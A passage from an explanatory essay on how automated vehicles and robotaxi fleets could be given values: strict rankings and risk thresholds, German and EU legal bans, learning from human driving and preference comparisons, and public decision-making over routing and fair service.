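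| Cross the line and pass wide | 3 in 10 million | yes | none |

The car follows the cyclist, because following carries a risk of 2 in 10 million and crossing the line carries a risk of 3 in 10 million. It would keep following even if the line went on for twenty kilometres. If rain raises the risk of following to 4 in 10 million, the car crosses the line to reduce the cyclist's risk by one in 10 million. A strict ranking therefore allows crossing whenever it is even slightly safer for the cyclist than every legal option. Traffic law, the second-ranked value, has hardly any influence, because it matters only when two risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens with estimated probabilities. The double line also protects oncoming drivers. If their safety counts only as part of the second rank, the car would put them in serious danger for a tiny reduction in the cyclist's risk.

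The Delft guidelines avoid these results because they are looser than a strict ranking. The car obeys the law by default, but a carefully limited breach is allowed if it protects vulnerable users or serves a collective interest, such as sparing other road users discomfort or confusion, as long as safety is fully maintained. A breach that serves only the passengers' convenience is not allowed. Most people would probably find this sensible, but a programmer would still need to know how much confusion justifies crossing a double line. The researchers say the interviews show how hard it is to build a fixed hierarchy into a car, and they have not yet implemented their own hierarchy in a planner.

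### Rankings that depend on the situation

One of the Delft experts pointed out that a Dutch cyclist usually keeps going until a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, which people in California might consider immoral. So a single ranking for all places and trips is unlikely to suit everyone.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating where each ranking applies. Engineers already define an automated vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions (road type, weather, speed) in which they consider it safe to operate. The proposed "value-aligned" domain also specifies a ranking of goals, the conditions for entering and leaving the domain, and the person or system that takes over when the car leaves it.

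In their example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic freely, because the three goals are unranked. It may start making these trade-offs only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20 per cent longer, and if the car is 85 per cent confident that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. The passenger with the meeting could lose three minutes behind the cyclist on a 20-minute trip. That is a 15 per cent delay, so a car with the same setting would not ask.

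AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain account by the same researchers, adds that a car could defer to a fleet management system. That suits slow decisions, such as whether to accept a delay, but not choices the car must make within a second. Rakow and colleagues require a manoeuvre prepared in advance for cases where no answer arrives in time. Deferring also gives the decision to someone with an interest in it. A passenger can reasonably decide whether to arrive late to save energy, but has no standing to decide how close the car may pass to a cyclist. A fleet operator that earns more from faster trips is hardly neutral either. The proposal is so far only a design, and the researchers leave open how often a car may set a value aside before the car counts as misaligned.

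### Legal bans

In 2017 a commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated and connected driving. The rules rank human life above animals and property. In unavoidable crashes, they prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but accept that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable.

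The commission could only advise, but in 2021 the German parliament put the core of its advice into the Road Traffic Act. As amended, the act requires a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers someone's life, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, contain a similar ban. Under these rules, a company could not program its cars to follow the public's preference for sparing the young in a crash.

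The German act combines a ranking with a ban, and engineers have to implement the two differently. The ranking compares outcomes, while the ban restricts what a planner may take into account, so no rule's violation score may depend on age or gender. An inspector could test this by replacing an adult with a child in a simulated unavoidable crash and checking whether the car changes its path. The inspector would have to account for other differences, because a child also moves differently and suffers different injuries at the same speed.

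The ban is narrow. It doesn't stop a car from slowing down near a school, because that reduces danger without selecting a victim. It also gives little guidance on the statistical trolley problem, which arises outside unavoidable crashes and involves trade-offs between cyclists and passengers rather than between young and old people.

### Thresholds bring trade-offs back

The cyclist case showed that a strict ranking lets a tiny gain in safety outweigh any delay. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses the problem by giving each rule a threshold:

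*r*(path) = max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0)

Here *ρ* is the risk that the path will violate the rule, measured in whatever way the designer chooses, and *γ* is the most risk the designer will tolerate. All paths with a risk below *γ* count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked rules can determine which is chosen.

In her example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of people on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Someone may trip into the road, and some pedestrians will cross if they think the car is slowing down for them. The probabilities are illustrative.

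| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed squared | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, one metre further out | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently increases the expected violation nearly eightfold here because it invites people to cross. The rules rank avoiding pedestrians first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. With no tolerance for risk, hard braking and moving out tie on the first rule, and hard braking wins on the second because it keeps the car in its lane. The car would therefore stop abruptly for every group of people on a pavement.

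If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car keeps going. With a lower tolerance it brakes hard, or moves out if the lane rule allows a metre's deviation. If the designer considers only the worst case and tolerates a squared impact speed of between 175 and 225, the car can slow gently. Any of the four manoeuvres can be the best one under the same ranking, depending on the thresholds. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for the sake of traffic flow. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would be unacceptable for a real fleet, which passes such groups millions of times a year.

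Even a much lower threshold leaves a problem. Suppose a planner treats any risk to a cyclist below 5 in 10 million as acceptable. It then treats a pass with a risk of 4 in 10 million as no worse than one with a risk of 1 in 10 million, and chooses the riskier pass if it is a second quicker. If the hypothetical 3,000-car fleet did this on all of its 22 million passes a year, there would be between six and seven additional injuries. Small changes in risk override everything else if there is no threshold, and are ignored below the threshold if there is one. The Dutch group's formula had the same difficulty.

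Defenders of ranking can reply that they promised only to make trade-offs visible, not to abolish them. A weighted formula sets a trade-off between every pair of values, and most of those trade-offs are never discussed. A ranked policy needs an order and a few thresholds, which a regulator can state as probabilities of a collision. Above the threshold the order still holds, and no saving of time can justify more risk. Wongpiromsarn also proves that if another path would have done better on one rule, the chosen path must do better on some other rule that is not lower in rank. The company can name that rule to a regulator or to an injured person's family.

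The reply is convincing for serious dangers. For small ones, a rulebook would need another safety rule, ranked lower and level with delay, so that the planner still weighed a cyclist's remaining risk against other people's time. The Munich planner already works this way, capping risk and weighing competing considerations below the cap. On an ordinary street, where the risk of nearly every pass is below the cap, the weights would still determine how much room a cyclist gets.

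## The view that values should be learned from human behaviour and feedback

Some researchers want a fleet to learn its values from how people drive and how they judge driving, because people know more about driving than they can write down as weights, ceilings and rankings. A driver leaves a cyclist more room on a windy day without being able to say how many extra centimetres are needed. A passenger couldn't say either, but will notice when the car passes too close.

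Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it impossible to write a reward function for driving by hand. A reward function is the reverse of a cost function, so better driving gets a higher score. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) makes the milder claim that writing one is tedious, whereas the desired behaviour is easy to demonstrate with recordings of real traffic.

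Written formulas also fail in scenes their designers did not foresee. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a formula that many researchers use to score planned paths. A car fails the formula's lane-keeping test if it stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds. Trained human drivers failed the test in 10 to 13 per cent of recorded scenes, often for good reasons such as moving over to get past a stopped vehicle. An engineer can add an exception for stopped vehicles, but other cases will follow. The paper on *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of unusual events, notes that time to collision is hard to measure when the obstacle is a flock of birds (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

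### Copying recorded driving

The simplest method is imitation. Engineers record human driving and train a neural network to closely match the drivers' paths. Whatever the driver did counts as evidence of what the car should do. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". That network runs a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, but a company could train a robotaxi the same way.

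*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to improve end-to-end driving networks, describes two weaknesses of training them to imitate recorded human driving. Small errors accumulate, because a car that drifts slightly from the lane's centre reaches positions that the recordings rarely contain, and then drifts further. Closeness to the human path is also a poor measure of quality, because two paths can be equally close to it even if one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

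Imitation also favours common behaviour over good behaviour. If nine in ten recorded drivers pass cyclists at one metre and the tenth passes at a metre and a half, the network will usually pass at one metre.

### Inferring the reward behind the driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would make the observed driving the best choice. Researchers typically describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as clearance and speed. An algorithm starts with initial weights, computes how a driver with those weights would drive, and adjusts them after comparing the result with the recordings. A car can then apply the inferred reward on roads that are not in the recordings.

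In the first example, waiting for the cyclist takes four seconds and gains half a metre of room. Suppose each second again carries a penalty of 1 point. If a driver waits, that driver's penalty for each missing ten centimetres must be at least 0.8 points. If the same driver squeezes past when the wait for that half metre would be six seconds, the penalty can be at most 1.2 points. Together, the two observations put it between 0.8 and 1.2 points.

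Drivers' behaviour doesn't show why they act as they do. A driver who waits behind a cyclist for fear of scratching the paint acts just like one who cares about the cyclist. If a fleet learned the first driver's concern, its cars could pass cyclists more closely once they had scratch-proof bodywork. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour ill-posed, because many reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. The method also assumes that drivers act rationally, as *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes. On that assumption, a tired driver's late braking would be interpreted as a preference for braking late.

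People may not want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. At a later session, the students rode as passengers with four driving styles, without being told that one was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own and believed that the style they preferred was their own. The sample was small and young, but the result gives researchers a reason to ask people to judge driving as well as demonstrate it.

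### Learning from comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that predicts which behaviour people would prefer. Raters see two paths for the same scene and choose the better one. The usual way to turn their choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

*R* is the score of each path. This is the formula used to obtain the Dutch students' weights, without the option of choosing neither. In a reward model, however, a neural network usually computes the score from a description of the scene and the path.

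Suppose path A waits behind the cyclist and passes wide, while path B squeezes past at once. An untrained network gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.6, which predicts that 40 per cent of raters will prefer A, but 80 out of 100 do. Training raises A's score and lowers B's until A leads by about 1.39, which the formula converts to 80 per cent. Engineers then train a driving policy to maximise reward. Such a policy would choose A every time, so the 20 raters who preferred B have no influence on how the car passes.

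The gap measures how far raters agree rather than how much the choice matters. If 99 raters in 100 prefer steering round a pothole to driving through it, the gap is 4.6, more than three times the gap for the cyclist. A policy that adds up rewards over a trip could then treat avoiding the pothole as more important than avoiding a close pass. To prevent this, researchers would have to ask people to compare a close pass with a pothole directly.

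Many developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the driving network itself, making the preferred path more likely and the rejected path less likely. Yang and colleagues report that preference methods for driving usually work this way.

### What developers have published

Waymo's raters judged possible paths for a car at moments when it had to make an important decision. For each moment, software proposed up to 64 paths and passed about a dozen to the raters, who chose three and scored each out of ten. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and could deduct more when faults occurred together. The raters could therefore use their own judgement only within a scale that treated one safety fault as equal to two lapses of efficiency.

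A planner earns a high score by choosing a path close to one the raters liked. It scores at least 4 even if it copies a path the raters gave a 1, so the measure doesn't separate poor driving from terrible driving. Of the six planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, the best scored 7.99, and its developers had used the raters' score as its training reward. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (October 2026) still used the measure.

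Song and colleagues, some of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a model to choose the better of two driving paths, one of which a human had driven. On 1,166 test pairs, it agreed 76 per cent of the time with the one person whose preferences it was tested against, the paper's main author. For the 4,564 training pairs, the researchers assumed that the human path was better in one type of scene and had GPT-5 choose in the other. A judge who knew which path was the human's and always picked it would have agreed with the main author on 78 per cent of the test pairs.

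The researchers also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) removed more unclear pairs from the same collection, leaving 862, before using it to test another judge. This filtering makes the test cleaner, but it may also remove the cases on which careful drivers disagree, where a fleet most needs guidance.

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the carmaker Li Auto's records of moments when drivers took over from the software. They selected 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving and rewarded a planner for staying close to the human paths. Five professional annotators then compared planners on 199 clips, chosen because the original planner had strayed from the desired style. The annotators judged the retrained planner at least as good at being aggressive in 75 per cent of comparisons.

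In one scene, the original planner followed vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists), while the retrained one overtook them in the opposite lane. Li and colleagues call this more efficient. The preference came from the drivers who took over, and nobody asked the people being overtaken. The planner also did very well on a public benchmark that includes collisions, but that separate test didn't use Li Auto's data and doesn't establish that the aggressive version is safe.

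In some of this work, no person expresses a preference. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator to score the paths, then sorts them by two cut-off values. Yang and colleagues use a vision-language model, which is software that processes images and text, to generate the preference pairs. Such methods save money, but the values come from whoever designed or trained the evaluator.

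### Two raters and 200 crashes

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) at Stony Brook University applied reward learning to unavoidable crashes. Their software is meant to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. The group wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is represented by 40 numbers describing features such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction.

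A codebook labelled the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in each scenario as "utilitarian". That action was keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. Separately, two people from a college population, neither with a formal background in these ethical theories, compared pairs of simulated manoeuvres and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from their choices. The policy's total reward weighted this learned score at 0.7 and a hand-written safety score at 0.3.

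After two million training steps, the policy matched the casualty-minimising label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 58 per cent. A policy that always swerved left would match half the labels in the full set.

When the researchers trained the policy on the hand-written reward alone, without human feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this one is the best value reached during training. It is also probably an average over training episodes, since no whole number of scenarios out of 40, 160 or 200 gives 90.3 per cent. Still, the difference is large, and the run shows that the policy could learn the labels when its reward matched them.

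Mbrice and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the raters' values. They report that the policy favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios, and conclude that the raters rewarded heroism and disliked actively redirecting harm. But the label counts only pedestrians, so a car that spared pedestrians at its passengers' expense would normally match the label.

Other results suggest that training went wrong. The policy swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left, although a dislike of redirecting harm should apply equally to both directions. The learned reward also levelled off while casualties kept rising. The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the reward model had learned accidental features of the comparisons.

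The study shows that a reward learned from two people's comparisons can lead a policy away from the rule its designers wrote down. It can't establish what people in general prefer, and Mbrice and colleagues limit their finding to these two raters. If the public were evenly divided over self-sacrifice, two people picked at random would both favour it one time in four. When two raters disagree about which of two options is better, the Bradley-Terry model draws the options' scores together, as it would if both raters were indifferent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains a separate reward model for each evaluator and combines the models by vote, but with only two evaluators, any disagreement between the models produces a tie. The Stony Brook group reports neither how many comparisons its raters made nor how often they agreed.

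The researchers also ran a "Kantian" condition, in which the correct action was to keep course in all 200 scenarios. The policy learned this reliably. A program that ignored the pedestrians would also get every answer right, so the result is no evidence of Kantian reasoning, and Mbrice and colleagues present it only as a control. It shows that the training software runs and can converge. It can't rule out a reward model that confuses left and right, because the task never required distinguishing them.

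### Habits nobody endorses

Recorded driving includes speeding, close passes and rolling through stop signs. Even trained drivers don't always drive as an expert would like. In about 40 per cent of the DriveCritic test pairs where the human had made unusually slow progress, the annotator preferred the faster alternative.

Speeding is harder to filter out because some developers defend it. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. In 708 European samples where the system was over the limit, it stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases. Matching traffic may well reduce overtaking, but the median speed reflects only what drivers do and leaves out the people who live on the street.

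Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that a Belgian road-safety group had tested the system around Brussels. The car sped in 55 per cent of the tests in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*. With the braking assumed earlier for the street past a school, a car needs nearly 17 metres to stop from 44 km/h, compared with nine from 30 km/h. The car also tried four times in one drive to overtake the same cyclist on a street where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver stopped it each time.

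These results look like copied habits, but they don't prove imitation. The car displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the 30 km/h zones, so it may have misjudged what was legal. According to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*, a Swedish transport authority has recommended a vote against Europe-wide approval unless Tesla disables the system's ability to exceed speed limits, a remedy that would work in either case.

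Developers can also combine learning with rules. One method in Yang and colleagues' survey prefers paths that are both close to human driving and score well on written safety rules. This deals with some bad driving habits, but only those that a written rule covers.

### Rare crashes and invisible risks

Serious conflicts are too rare for driving data to provide many examples. Waymo's researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual events. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. Most of the events involved situations such as roadworks, debris and difficult junctions, in which nobody had to choose who would be harmed.

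Comparisons help to some extent, because raters can judge invented scenes. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends them for estimating risk where safety-critical data are scarce, since people can say which of two situations is more dangerous without putting a number on either. But raters who judge invented crashes are answering hypothetical questions, much as they would in a survey.

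The statistical trolley problem is harder to address with human feedback. Two clips of a car passing a cyclist look almost the same if the car leaves ten centimetres more room in one of them, and both end without injury. Raters can't see so small a difference in risk, so a reward model trained on their ratings won't reflect it. They could judge the trade-off only if someone told them how many injuries to expect across the fleet, as in a discrete choice experiment.

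### Correcting a value nobody wrote down

Learned values are not written down as a rule or number that a cyclist could object to. Defenders of this approach can reply that a human driver's values are unstated too, and that nobody can replay the same moment for a driver with the cyclist 20 centimetres closer. Engineers can run this test on a reward model. If the score hardly changes, they have found a fault and can collect more comparisons to correct it.

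There is some evidence that learning from corrections works. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) turns each intervention in a driving simulator into a comparison between the corrected action and the one it replaced. Training only on the corrected actions led to poor performance, so the rejected actions also carried useful information. However, these tests used a neural network in place of a human supervisor. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds people's reasons to the training data, which might help distinguish concern for a cyclist's safety from concern about scratching the car.

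Learned values can also be represented in a form that people can read. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that learns how much weight a passenger gives to each of three named costs. The method assumes that passengers prefer the trip on which their average emotion score was higher, and so far the scores come from simulated passengers. A company could publish these weights, but a passenger's feelings are weak evidence of how much room a car should give a cyclist.

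Engineers still have to decide what counts as a fault. If 80 raters accept a pass at one metre and 20 object, the reward model will correctly reproduce the majority's view, but more comparisons of the same kind won't show whether the majority was right. Judging that requires a standard from outside the ratings, such as the law or a principle about sharing risk.

The reply also assumes that there is a reward model to test. Direct preference optimisation trains the driving network without a separate reward model, so engineers can at most reconstruct a score by comparing the network before and after training. A regulator who wanted to examine learned values separately from the driving would have to require a reward model for approval and check that the car drives as the model predicts.

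## The view that routes and service are public decisions

The methods described so far mostly govern how a car drives along a street. Routing and dispatch decisions come first, and they affect many people every day, most of whom will never be in an unavoidable crash. These people include residents who never ride, bus passengers stuck behind a stopped taxi, and people in districts the fleet doesn't serve.

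Cities already treat comparable decisions as public policy. Councils and transport authorities decide where buses run, how fast traffic may go and which streets to close to through traffic, often after hearings where residents can object. On this view, the objectives of a fleet large enough to affect a city's traffic should likewise be set through deliberation among the people it affects. They would hear evidence and one another's reasons before deciding, whereas a survey records what people think when asked. A company does not have the same authority to set the objectives, because it has a financial stake in them and uses roads that belong to everyone.

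### How a fleet's objectives are written

Fleet software typically minimises or maximises some quantity within certain limits. Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints*, write such an objective for a city where robotaxis run alongside the subway, bicycles and walking. The standard version minimises total travel time:

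*J* = Σ *t*ₐ*x*ₐ

Here *t*ₐ is the travel time on link *a*, and *x*ₐ is the number of people using that link in a given period. The limits cover fleet size, the number of robotaxis on each road, subway capacity and the travel budget of commuters in each area. The researchers add only a small penalty for the time cars spend driving empty. The limits on fleet size and road use restrict empty mileage, but within those limits a resident's wish for fewer empty cars has almost no influence on the result.

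Minimising total time treats a minute saved on a short commute like a minute saved on a long one. Ganassoli and colleagues therefore propose a second objective, which counts only the time beyond a threshold of 20 minutes and squares it:

*ε* = max(0, *T* − 20)

*T* is the average time for a given commute, and *ε* is the number of minutes by which *T* exceeds 20, or zero if it doesn't. The software minimises the average of *ε*² across commuters. A 30-minute commute therefore scores 100 and a 25-minute commute scores 25. Cutting five minutes from the first lowers the total by 75, and cutting five from the second lowers it by 25. Cutting five from a 20-minute commute doesn't change the total. The idea comes from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough rather than the same amount.

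A city can also require a minimum level of service. Suppose ten idle robotaxis can wait in the centre, where each would provide three rides an hour, or in an outer district, where each would provide one. A dispatcher that maximises rides puts all ten in the centre and provides 30 rides an hour. If the city requires two cars to wait in the outer district, the fleet provides 26. People can debate whether the guarantee is worth losing four rides an hour.

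Without such a requirement, the outer district is likely to get worse service. The review *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) concludes that an algorithm designed without attention to equity "inevitably prioritizes" trips that bring in more profit in less time. In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025), Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues contrast this with public transport, which also aims to serve areas of low demand. They built a minimum level of access into the software that repositions empty vehicles and tested it in a simulation of Shenzhen.

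Someone also has to decide where the guarantee applies. In earlier work, Jusup's group applied it to the whole map, including parks and rivers. The newer version covers only residential zones, which avoids sending cars to wait beside a river but gives no guarantee to a cleaner who finishes work on an industrial estate at midnight.

### One injury per 250,000 hours

Route choice can trade time against injury without anyone noticing. Suppose a residential street saves three minutes per trip compared with the main road, but using it adds one pedestrian injury per 5 million trips. A company that sends its cars down the street accepts one more injury for every 250,000 hours saved (5 million trips at three minutes each), though nobody has stated that rate.

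A routing formula could include the rate openly:

route cost = minutes + *λ* × expected injuries

The weight *λ* is the number of minutes the company would give up to prevent one injury. The car takes the residential street whenever *λ* is below 15 million. If the formula has no term for injuries, *λ* is zero, and the car would take the street even if it saved only three seconds. The company would then be accepting one injury for about every 4,200 hours saved. A router that considers only time therefore does not trade injuries for time at a consistent rate, because the rate depends on how much time each street saves.

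Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. If a fifth of the trips in a fleet of that size used such shortcuts, each year passengers would save about 260,000 hours and roughly one more pedestrian would be hurt.

Some economists would call this a good trade, since at $20 an hour the time saved per injury is worth $5 million. Someone who shares the contractualist principle in Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory would object that no single passenger gains more than three minutes, and that small conveniences don't add up to a reason for injuring somebody. The passengers also get all the time saved, while people on the street bear the injury, the noise and the traffic.

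A public body could settle the matter by setting a minimum number of hours saved per additional injury. If the minimum were 500,000, a three-minute saving would not justify the shortcut and a six-minute saving would just meet the standard. Residents would then know the rate and whom to complain to, as they do with a speed limit.

### What fairness costs in simulations

In Ganassoli and colleagues' simulation of Manhattan, fairer service made journeys only slightly longer. A company would have good reason to resist fairer service if it made everyone's journey much longer. The simulation included about 446,000 commuters a day and up to 24,000 robotaxis, more than Waymo plans to have in all its cities by the end of 2027.

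| Scenario | Average commute | Insufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total time | 14.26 min | 8.51 |
| Reduce commutes over 20 minutes | 14.63 min | 6.69 |
| The same, with free subway | – | 0.66 |
| The same, with all modes free | 12.35 min | 0.34 |

Concentrating on long commutes lowered the insufficiency score by 21 per cent and added 22 seconds to the average trip. Making the subway free lowered the score by a further 90 per cent. Fares mattered far more than the routing objective because many people in the outlying areas couldn't afford the faster options. A robotaxi company can change its routing objective, but only a public authority can make the subway free, which supports the view that a fleet's service belongs within wider transport policy.

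The model assumes that a planner can assign every commuter a route. It also averages the travel times of people making the same journey, so some of them could still have a long trip every day. The researchers suggest that commuters could take turns, for instance by spending tokens on faster trips.

Traffic congestion makes fairness harder to achieve. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, using trips from taxi records. They measured each trip's slowdown, its travel time divided by the time it would take on empty roads. They then compared the average slowdown of trips from different districts, adjusting for trip length. The gap in the table is the standard deviation of those district averages, so a smaller number means more even service.

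| City | How the fleet handles congestion | Average slowdown | Gap by starting district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Standard coordinator | 3.45 | 1.01 |
| | Priority for delayed cars | 4.56 | 1.32 |
| | Targeted rerouting | 2.84 | 0.56 |
| Chicago | Standard coordinator | 17.31 | 4.54 |
| | Priority for delayed cars | 20.51 | 5.05 |
| | Targeted rerouting | 17.09 | 4.16 |
| San Francisco | Standard coordinator | 4.60 | 1.23 |
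| | Priority for delayed cars | 5.68 | 1.28 |
| | Targeted rerouting | 4.51 | 1.20 |

Giving way to the car that has waited longest made service slower and less even in all three cities, although the rule sounds fair. It changed which car moved first at a crowded junction but left the cars on the same crowded routes. Hu and colleagues' method regularly picks the most delayed cars and reroutes them around places where cars have recently been waiting. It did better than the standard coordinator on both measures in all three cities, though only slightly outside Manhattan.

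In Manhattan, the fairness gain came mainly from avoiding congestion. Picking cars at random from all the delayed ones, instead of picking the most delayed, gave almost the same results. In Chicago, a simpler priority method produced the smallest gap, 3.83, but total travel time was about 7 per cent higher than with targeted rerouting.

Slowdowns of 17 are a sign that the simulation is a stress test, since every trip starts at the same moment, which doesn't happen in any real city. The measures also cover only the fleet's passengers. Rerouting cars around a jam may well send them down the residential street in the earlier example, but the results don't include the effects on people who live there.

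Other studies also suggest that fairness has to be an explicit aim. Ng, Raymer and colleagues (2025), in *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services*, redesigned Chicago's public transport on paper, once to minimise total costs and once to prioritise low-income areas. They counted the jobs people could reach within 45 or 60 minutes. Adding shared automated vehicles generally narrowed the gaps in job access between districts, particularly where public transport was poor, and they conclude that the vehicles help most when equity is part of the objective. They also cite an earlier study in which more equitable networks cost more overall.

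The definition of fairness also matters. *HCRide* (2025), a study of ride-hailing with human drivers, compared three definitions and found that one based on conditions at a given time and place did best on the study's own measures of passenger fairness. Engineers can compare the results of different definitions, but on this view, choosing between them is a question for the public.

### Nineteen experts and nine drivers

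A broader question is who should be allowed to own automated vehicles at all. In 2021, Dubljević, List and colleagues, in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, used multi-criteria decision analysis to compare four schemes. In this method, people score each option on many separate criteria, say how important each criterion is, and add up the weighted scores. The 19 participants were researchers in fields such as transport engineering, philosophy, computer science and public policy. They considered:

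- the present system, without automated vehicles;
- automated vehicles without regulation, with deployment left to companies;
- regulated vehicles that private individuals may own, with inspections and restricted operating areas;
- regulated vehicles that only commercial fleets may own, with stringent inspections and designated areas.

The experts scored 13 harms, including deaths, lost time, environmental damage, lost jobs and the marginalisation of particular communities. They also scored eight benefits of the three schemes with automated vehicles. They rated everything on a four-point scale, discussed the results at a workshop in February 2020 and rated it again on a ten-point scale.

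The present system scored highest for harm, followed by the unregulated scheme, regulated private ownership and regulated fleet-only ownership. Regulated fleet-only ownership also scored highest for benefits. The unregulated scheme matched or beat the others in only one benefit category, which included economic activity.

The definitions of the schemes probably explain much of this. The regulated vehicles have to pass inspections and stay within certain areas, while the unregulated ones can go anywhere. Two of the eight benefits were oversight and an appropriate role for government, which a regulated scheme provides almost by definition. Participants, most of whom co-wrote the article, also saw the group's earlier answers before scoring again, which tends to produce agreement.

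The result on marginalised communities is more informative about routes and service. The experts favoured regulated fleets but saw no clear difference between the schemes in how much they would harm those communities. The regulated-fleet scheme also didn't specify who would decide where the cars went.

Dubljević and colleagues acknowledge that their experts don't represent society. Some of the same researchers later interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers (Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*). The earlier article had suggested that losing driving jobs could be good overall if drivers found other work, because many people see the jobs as unsatisfying and unhealthy. The drivers disagreed. They said they enjoyed driving, worried about retraining, and wanted employers to be honest about what would happen to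 them.

The Uber and Lyft drivers also thought passengers would lose conversation, intuition and human knowledge. The 21 criteria did not explicitly include any of these. Nine drivers can't represent a whole profession, but they identified a mistaken assumption about their own lives that 19 experts had not corrected. The researchers conclude that drivers should inform policy but not have the final say.

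### What deliberation could settle

In a citizens' dialogue, a group chosen to resemble the population reviews evidence, questions experts and makes recommendations. For the residential street, participants would need to know about the three minutes saved, the injury rate, the number of cars and where different groups of people live. They could then recommend a minimum time saving per injury, a cap on cars per hour, or a ban at school opening and closing times.

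Discussion can change people's opinions, as it did in the British government's workshops on the careful-and-competent standard. But those workshops were about how safe a vehicle should be, not which streets it should use or whom it should serve.

Local deliberation can also make things less fair, even when everyone is free to speak. Residents with time, money and confidence are more likely to attend a meeting and keep robotaxis off their street, and the cars may then move to a poorer street nearby.

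The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dubljević and colleagues apply this idea to automated vehicles, and it offers a way to reduce the problem. Participants in a dialogue could agree on a city-wide injury rate and a cap per street before anyone sees which streets the rules would affect. This would imitate Rawls's condition imperfectly, because participants would still know whether they own a car or live on a main road. It also wouldn't settle how to combine their remaining disagreements.

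### How coordination can entrench inequality

A fleet can disadvantage a group without any single decision looking wrong. A car may wait in the centre because the next customer is likely to be there, or take a side street to avoid a congested avenue. But when thousands of cars follow the same rules every day, people outside the centre regularly wait longer for a ride, and residents of the side street get the traffic.

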